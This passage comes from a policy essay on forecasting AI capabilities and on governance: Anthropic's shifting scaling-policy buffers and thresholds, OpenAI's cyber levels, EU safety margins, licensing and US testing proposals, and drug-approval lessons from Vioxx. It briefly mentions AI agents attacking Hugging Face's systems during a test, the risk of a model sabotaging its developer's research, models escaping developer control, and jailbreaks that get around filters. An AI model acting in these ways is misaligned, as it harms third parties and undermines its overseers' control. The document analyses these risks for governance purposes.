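The table assumes that capabilities grow smoothly, but a company trains models one at a time, and most of the growth happens during a few large runs. Suppose that a run lasts 120 days and ends at 15 units of effective compute, with the chips working at a constant rate. It passes four units on day 32 and six units on day 48. Those 16 days are shorter than the month or so that Anthropic's 2024 policy allows for a full round of testing. The example is simplified, since a half-trained large model may be weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute, but it shows that a yearly average is a poor guide to growth within a single run.

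Dangerous capabilities can also grow faster than effective compute suggests. A buffer measured in average performance would have given little indication of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in cyberattack tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first policy in 2024, it thought that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale and that the risk from an imprecise buffer was minimal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

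Tests can understate what a model can do. An evaluation has to bring out the model's best performance, because a thief or a determined user might do the same. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. But if a test detects a capability only after the model has grown threefold beyond the intended trigger, only 2x of a 6x buffer remains, which is less than the interval between tests.

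Finally, models improve after training through better prompting, fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic informally estimates this improvement at 3x a year, or about 1.7x in six months. That exceeds the 1.5x margin left after a test at the fourfold interval, so the developer can use up the margin without starting a new training run.

### From a fixed buffer to the benefit of the doubt

Anthropic dropped the 6x figure for its safety buffer in October 2024. Its review had found that the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish a buffer, and that Anthropic's methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to say how large a buffer should be, so the rule failed because of poor measurement before anyone could find out whether 6x was enough.

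The company also extended the three-month test interval to six months. The latest round of tests had been three days late, and Anthropic thought the old schedule made its staff put frequency ahead of quality. The change is reasonable if the earlier tests were poor, but it allows more growth between tests. At 35x a year, effective compute grows about 5.9-fold in six months, which would have used up nearly all of the old buffer. Anthropic kept the separate fourfold rule, so large training gains would still lead to an earlier test.

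Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement that staff make a convincing case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous capability. If they couldn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had reached it and apply the stronger safeguards. The company recognised that it might have to do this for a long time with models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold. It accepted that, because its tests were imprecise, some models would get stronger safeguards than they needed.

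Anthropic first made major use of this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the weights. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could do so. Anthropic didn't need a precise forecast or measurement of the capability, because it only had to recognise that it was unsure.

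But the safeguards had to exist by then, and Anthropic did need a forecast for that. In September 2023 it was already preparing them and expected that they might become relevant "in the next year or two". It activated them 20 months later, so the forecast was right. The buffer alone could not have provided that much time. At growth of 15x a year, a buffer that covered both a fourfold test interval and 20 months of work would have to be about 365x. This is an upper estimate, because Anthropic might have built the safeguards faster under pressure, but it started the work long before a test could have shown that they were needed.

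The company also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation. Until then, the standard had covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Since then, it has not required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that a stolen model was a less likely route to mass misuse than a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a released model's safeguards) and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The argument is plausible, but the timing shows a weakness of voluntary commitments, since the company can still change what they require as the capability approaches.

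### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

By early 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with another capability, the automation of AI research. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As it had promised to do for its more capable models, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

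Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind. It separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, as goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, which safeguards they have, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up important research and Anthropic has removed significant material from the public version.

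Anthropic still promises to delay, but only under conditions that depend on competitors. If it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. Unlike the old policy, the new one therefore requires Anthropic to forecast what other companies will soon be able to build.

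The roadmap has produced some results. One goal was to find ways around the filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months before the target date, with an automated system that it compared with its outside programmes. But Anthropic set the goal and graded the result, and missing the goal would not have obliged it to pause.

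### Later versions and a threshold met by forecast

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 several times:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies that the research threshold concerns the speed of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic may still pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
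| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again and changes how Anthropic shares its Risk Reports |

The research threshold shows how hard it is to define a capability in advance, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it can be met in two ways. The first is if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective compute normally grew 9x a year, a doubled rate would mean about 81x, or two years of progress in one. The doubling doesn't count if AI tools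 only make up for a slowdown elsewhere.

Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it might soon reach the threshold, and its filing of 10 November treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing's explanation that the decision rests on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold.

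These statements are compatible, but the policy has moved far from its 2023 form, in which a test on an existing model was supposed to trigger the safeguards. In November 2026, a forecast triggered them instead. Relying on a forecast makes sense for a capability that could speed up all the others. At 81x a year, the original 6x buffer would last less than five months and leave about five weeks after a test at the fourfold interval, so waiting for proof in a finished model would be risky. But outsiders find it harder to check a company's expectations than its test results, and a company can avoid triggering its safeguards by forecasting less progress.

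Anthropic later announced a delay that its policy hadn't clearly required. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in general releases.

### Why the promise changed

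Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence published the same day, accepts that some readers will miss the "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy. It also cites earlier warnings that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

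The older texts partly support this defence. The 2023 policy had an amendment procedure and allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. But the 2023 policy also warned against a "race to the bottom" and stated that the dangers of other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk. An outsider who read this had good reason to expect more than version 3.0 provides.

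Critics consider the change a broken promise. In a dispute over Anthropic's record, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed version 3.0 among his objections because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about the risks. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but they don't answer the complaint that it withdrew its commitments. Those commitments had allowed outsiders to predict what the company would do when safety became expensive.

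*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reaches a more mixed judgement. They prefer honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it won't keep, and they value the new reports and roadmaps, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Whether the new policy is better on balance depends, in their view, on how Anthropic carries it out and how others react.

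Better forecasts would have solved only some of these problems. Anthropic misjudged which capabilities to worry about. In 2024 it decided that the level of autonomy it had chosen as a trigger a year earlier didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. It also put cyberattacks on a list for further study instead of giving them a formal threshold, and the main table of version 3.0 has no separate row for them. Less than two months after that version, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in AISI's simulated attack. A policy based on capability is as exposed to such failures of foresight as one based on compute, because somebody has to choose the capabilities in advance.

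The abandoned buffer and the increasingly subjective judgements about automated research are measurement problems. Even if Anthropic had known exactly when a capability would appear, it could still have had trouble recognising it in a particular model. The 2024 precautionary rule helps with this because it makes uncertainty a reason to act.

Precaution doesn't help with incentives. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally would apply even if its forecasts and tests were perfect, because the company that stopped would still be at a disadvantage. Precaution can make this problem worse, since the company would have to accept that disadvantage before anyone has shown that the danger is real. Anthropic recommends that third parties, preferably through national regulation, decide which developers must prove that their models are safe and whether the proof is good enough.

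### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar but has formal levels for cyberattack capability. A model is at the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. At the Critical level, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

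OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached it. About seven months later, in September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical and limited access to its full cyber capabilities. Epoch's trend implies about eight points of general progress over that period, which is not enough information to predict that a model would move from High to Critical in one skill.

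The levels meant OpenAI had already decided what kind of attack capability would call for stronger safeguards, but it still had to prepare the Critical safeguards quickly. If they take longer than seven months to build, a developer can't wait until a model reaches High before starting on them. They must also apply during development, so a test just before release is too late. OpenAI's framework has the same incentive problem as Anthropic's, because it allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

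### Safety margins in the EU code of practice

Europe has kept the idea of a buffer but doesn't prescribe its size. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, developers define levels of risk, usually by capability, and decide in advance which risks they would accept. That decision must include a safety margin to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have already reached.

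This is close to the reasoning behind Anthropic's 6x buffer, but it takes more account of the errors that undermined that buffer. The code sets no number, which avoids a figure that nobody can measure but lets two companies choose very different margins and both call them appropriate. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The underlying duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is law, however, and the Commission can enforce it. Unlike a company's own board, the Commission has no commercial reason to accept a thin margin, but its small evaluation unit will have to judge whether the company's forecast of its next model is good.

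## Approval before training or release: licensing proposals and United States pre-release testing

Under the EU's code of practice, a company judges whether its own safety margin is wide enough, and the Commission can object afterwards. An approval regime would make the company wait until an authority agreed. The company might need approval to train a model, to release it, or both. Both kinds of approval are called "licensing", but they require very different amounts of foresight.

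### What the approver can examine

Before training, a developer can show the authority only a plan. Before release, it can hand over a finished model.

| What the authority wants to know | Evidence before training | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A planned figure | A final figure |
| Dangerous capabilities | A prediction based on earlier models | Test results, which may understate what the model can do |
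| Safeguards against misuse | A design | Working filters that testers can attack |
| Protection of the weights | Security that inspectors can check | The same, but after months in which a thief could have struck |
| Use by customers | A guess | A launch plan, which may change |

A frontier training run takes roughly two to six months, during which the best score on Epoch's index rises by about two to seven points. An authority deciding before GPT-6 Astra's training could have predicted its general score correctly and still not foreseen its success against AISI's Zero Energy network. An authority deciding before release could have tested the finished model on that network, if the test already existed. Such tests take months to build, so this authority can measure the results but still has to guess in advance which tests it will need.

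### Permission to train

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a national licensing regime could develop. At first, companies would only notify the government of planned training runs above a compute threshold. Belfield considers 10^26 FLOP the emerging standard. Later, companies would submit a risk assessment with evidence about expected capabilities, information security and testing plans. This could be a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. Eventually, regulators could approve or refuse individual runs, as they do with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

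Governments could enforce this by giving advanced chips only to companies that take part. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an unreported training run.

Belfield assumes that more compute and data will keep reliably improving the largest models. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if this stopped, or if huge data centres became unnecessary because of better algorithms or training spread over many sites. A dangerous model could then come from a training run too small to need approval.

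The forecast for an individual run can also be wrong. If the regulator underestimates a model's capabilities, it approves the run, and the company then has a dangerous model that someone might steal or misuse. If the regulator overestimates them, it blocks a harmless run and probably never learns of its mistake, because nobody trains the model. To limit the damage from underestimates, Belfield proposes tests during training and another decision before release, when regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

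A pause triggered by compute relies even less on evidence about a particular model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to stop all training above a set amount of compute, partly through limits built into the chips. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because such tests can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of. They mention two figures common in regulatory proposals, 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster.

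A limit on cluster speed alone would miss some training runs that a limit on total operations would stop. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, a sixth of the cluster limit. At 40% of that peak, they would still pass the total limit of 10^25 operations in about 18 days.

Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They suggest that an expert panel revise it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The panel wouldn't need to forecast algorithmic progress, but it could act only after somebody had built the more efficient model. If efficiency improved threefold a year and the panel met annually, then just before a meeting a developer could use 10^25 operations to match the performance that had required 3 × 10^25 a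 year earlier. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin, because the capability tests used to set the new threshold are still imprecise.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy one not yet released. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them.

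The length of this pause would depend on hiring and rule-making, so legislators wouldn't have to predict when AI will become dangerous. But its scope would depend on a compute threshold that about 30 models had passed by April 2025. A ban on modifying these models could also prevent a developer from retraining one to remove a dangerous behavior, unless the rules made an exception.

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by capability. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes in this definition any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. Officials would therefore have to judge what a model could do after modification, even if they could test its current abilities.

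California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, took a less demanding approach. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Before using it commercially or releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. Individual training runs would not have needed state approval, so developers would not have had to convince an official of their predictions in advance.

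A wrong forecast would mainly have affected which models the bill covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous and that focusing on the largest might give the public a false sense of security. The cost condition could have left another gap, because the bill would not have covered training runs of 10^26 operations once they became cheap enough.

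In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful work, usually starts from an existing model. Testers can examine that model and its later versions, so the safety case doesn't have to rely entirely on predictions. If a forecast is wrong, the next check may reveal the error before the run ends. This approach also covers training that adds a lot of capability with little compute, which a compute threshold can miss. However, the developer writes the safety case and knows far more about the run than any reviewer.

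### Voluntary testing in the United States

The United States does not require federal approval before a model is trained or released. Testing is voluntary and run partly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

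Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Testing these versions shows what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could do with it, which may be much more than an ordinary customer could. The agreements also cover assessments after release, so CAISI can correct an earlier judgement.

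The White House was considering a stricter system at the time because Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed national security officials. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the proposed system to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Officials would clear advanced models for the public only after safety testing. The comparison fits approval before release, since a drug company seeking approval to sell gives the agency a finished product and trial results.

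President Trump chose a weaker version of his executive order than an early draft that would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft he rejected in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

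The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyberattack capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model and help select trusted partners for early use.

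The government gets this access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The public launch may come considerably later, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The order gives officials no power to stop a release if the tests go badly.

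Because the NSA judges existing models, it doesn't have to predict their cyber skills from training compute. But someone still had to choose cyberattack as the capability that matters, so the order wouldn't cover a model with modest cyber skills and dangerous knowledge of biology. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks.

Outsiders can't judge how well the system works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a nonprofit, wants public thresholds, a time limit after which a developer can release the model by default, and a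 way to contest decisions. These changes would let a developer plan for a review, even if it couldn't predict the result.

Britain's testing is also voluntary. Anthropic reportedly did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it, which a legal briefing on Mondaq calls a first for a major model. AISI needed access to the existing model, and a better forecast of its capabilities would not have provided that.

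### Proposals after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By late November, several proposals included mandatory evaluations before deployment, but none had become law, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Many of the leading proposals would instead give the government an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. If officials are unsure about a model, an approval rule keeps it off the market, while an emergency power leaves it in use until they have enough evidence to act.

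The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). After the elections, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The sponsors of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, released an outline on 19 November but had not yet published the full text. The bill combines safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

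Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher bar for stopping a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Officials would have much more evidence than they would before a training run, but they would still have to predict harm.

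Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license AI companies as well as models. Her framework would require companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and would require approval before high-risk systems are released. She presented it in October, but it had not been introduced as a bill by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter can regulate a company's behavior even when no one knows what its next model will do, but ten years is a long time to rely on the original conditions.

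Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. If Democrats held at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats and all voted to override, they would still need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

### Is earlier approval worth its cost?

The best argument for requiring approval before training is that some harms can occur before a developer releases a model. Thieves can steal the model's weights, the developer can use it to speed up AI research, and the model can attack other systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Approval before public release would come too late to prevent any of these. Regulators could require a separate approval before internal use, when they would have a model to examine,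 but that wouldn't prevent harm during training.

Requiring approval also gives people time. Wiblin wants AI development to slow down while models are near human level, so that companies can examine them and improve their safety methods. He worries that AI research could become fully automated as early as 2027. Waiting for evidence from finished models could then leave too little time to respond. But if he is wrong, society would bear the burden of a delay it may not have needed.

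Delays are a serious drawback in a fast-moving industry. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and a 30-day review would have taken up about half of that time. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that businesses that depend on these models would also have to wait. Delays can also be dangerous for cyber defence, because hospitals and banks may need a new model to find their security weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. Giving trusted partners early access reduces this problem only for those partners.

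Requiring approval may also protect large companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that AI companies' lobbying for new rules while seeking antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", according to Mondaq. Belfield replies that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run, and that only a few companies can afford such runs. This is convincing as long as the threshold rises as frontier runs grow, but a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies with fewer lawyers and testers.

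Officials could also use their discretion against companies they dislike. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about the government's role in choosing trusted partners. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen safeguards for military use. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but both are harder to provide when the threshold is classified.

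Finally, approval may not cover everything that affects a model's abilities. Later reinforcement learning can produce abilities that an approved training plan didn't predict, and a developer can still change the software around an approved model, called the harness. A regulator that had tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the weaker of the two harnesses would have badly underestimated the model, even if it had run the test correctly.

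## Drugs, medical devices and aircraft: approval before sale and surveillance after it

Kevin Hassett proposed drug approval as a model for vetting AI. The approval systems for drugs, medical devices and aircraft all have long records of successes and mistakes. In each industry, an authority examines a finished product before it goes on sale, and companies and officials monitor it afterwards. These records show how much an approver can learn from a finished product and how much it still has to assume.

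### What a drug trial can rule out

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases before asking for approval. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a small group, often a few dozen healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2 it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to get a first indication of whether it works. In phase 3 the company compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in several hundred to several thousand patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Studies after approval make up phase 4.

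Even the decisive trials usually enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, MDedge reports. A simple calculation shows what a trial of a given size can miss.

Suppose that a side effect strikes a proportion p of the people who take a drug, and that n people take it in a trial. If the cases are independent, the probability that nobody in the trial suffers the side effect is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

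n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If none of n people suffers an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

| People who took the drug, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of seeing no case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 90% |
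| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, the trial only just rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A trial of that size would probably miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, but about 2,000 people would suffer it if 20 million took the drug.

The rule also assumes that later patients resemble the people in the trial. It applies to harms that hardly ever occur without the drug, such as a rare form of liver failure. If a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, the effect is harder to detect because some patients in the comparison group also fall ill.

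### What the FDA learned after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of them had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker.

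The later safety events show that approval left much about these drugs' safety unsettled, even though the FDA had trial results for the finished product and took a median of 311 days to review them. Such an event doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake, since almost all of the drugs stayed on the market and doctors could use a new warning to decide who should avoid them.

### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a serious harm that emerged after approval. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The safety data then covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke, according to the FDA.

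David J. Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee that a Merck trial before Vioxx's approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack on a low dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). An FDA medical officer had also noted in 1999 that patients on Vioxx had about three times as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo. The numbers of patients were small, and an FDA official later said that the evidence had not been strong enough to raise alarms (Los Angeles Times, *Early Vioxx Alarms Alleged*, 2004).

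Larger trials followed. Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004), in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, give these results, which count heart attacks and strokes and, in the first two trials, deaths:

| Trial | Reported | Patients | Compared with | Rate on Vioxx | Rate in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 2000 | 8,076 | Naproxen | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| ADVANTAGE | 2003 | 5,557 | Naproxen | 0.4% | 0.3% |
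| APPROVe | 2004 | 2,600 | Placebo | 3.5% | 1.9% |

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that Vioxx was damaging the heart or that naproxen, an older painkiller, was protecting it. Merck preferred the second explanation, and regulators accepted it. In April 2002 the FDA added the heart risk to the label, but under "precautions" rather than "warnings". Graham says the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

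The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran in the hope of showing that Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. The trial compared the drug with a placebo for up to three years, and the difference in heart attacks and strokes was too clear to explain away. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

Whether a better trial before 1999 would have found the danger depends partly on when the harm begins. The FDA says that APPROVe showed no added risk during the first 18 months. If so, no six-month trial could have detected it. But the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reports data that are also compatible with a risk that began early. It counts 59 serious events on Vioxx and 34 on placebo, a 79% higher rate with a 95% interval of 17% to 173%. If the risk was constant, the standard sample-size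 formula gives about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting APPROVe's difference over three years, and nearly 10,000 over six months.

Merck and the FDA could perhaps have recognized the risk sooner from the trials they had. Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials and found a 35% higher risk in the data available by June 2001, though the result was only borderline significant. Merck called the methods flawed, and MDedge notes that all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company.

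The number of deaths is also disputed. Graham's study estimated nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He told the Senate that the risks found in Merck's trials implied 88,000 to 139,000 cases instead, and that 30 to 40% of those people had probably died, which is about 26,000 to 55,600 deaths. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sandra Kweder of the FDA objected that these figures came from a calculation and were "not real deaths". Nobody can identify most of the victims, because an older person who has a heart attack on Vioxx might have had one anyway. Kweder's objection doesn't show that the deaths did not occur, but Graham's highest figure for cases is about five times his lowest, so the toll can be estimated only roughly.

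### Why the reports came too late

Drug surveillance relies heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. They probably report fewer than one in ten of the serious ones, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. These reports are enough to reveal a strange new illness, but a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller for a heart attack. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, reports in the World Health Organization's database linking the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks crossed the statistical threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market.

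Hospital records might have revealed Vioxx's heart-attack risk much earlier. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals had risen well above their usual level by January 2000, eight months after the drug went on sale, and that the excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. Data from two hospitals can't prove that Vioxx was responsible, since other things also changed in those years. But the pattern suggests that regulators should count harms across a whole population as well as wait for reports. This could also apply to AI, because victims of ordinary online fraud usually can't tell whether a model helped the criminal.

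Graham also blamed the FDA's organisation. The office that had approved a drug decided what to do when problems appeared, so to act, its staff would have had to admit they might have been wrong. He objected, too, that the FDA wanted 95% certainty of harm before it acted, which put the burden of proof on people with concerns. His superiors disputed much of his account. Still, surveillance reduces the need for foresight only if somebody is willing to act on what it finds.

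### The cost of delay

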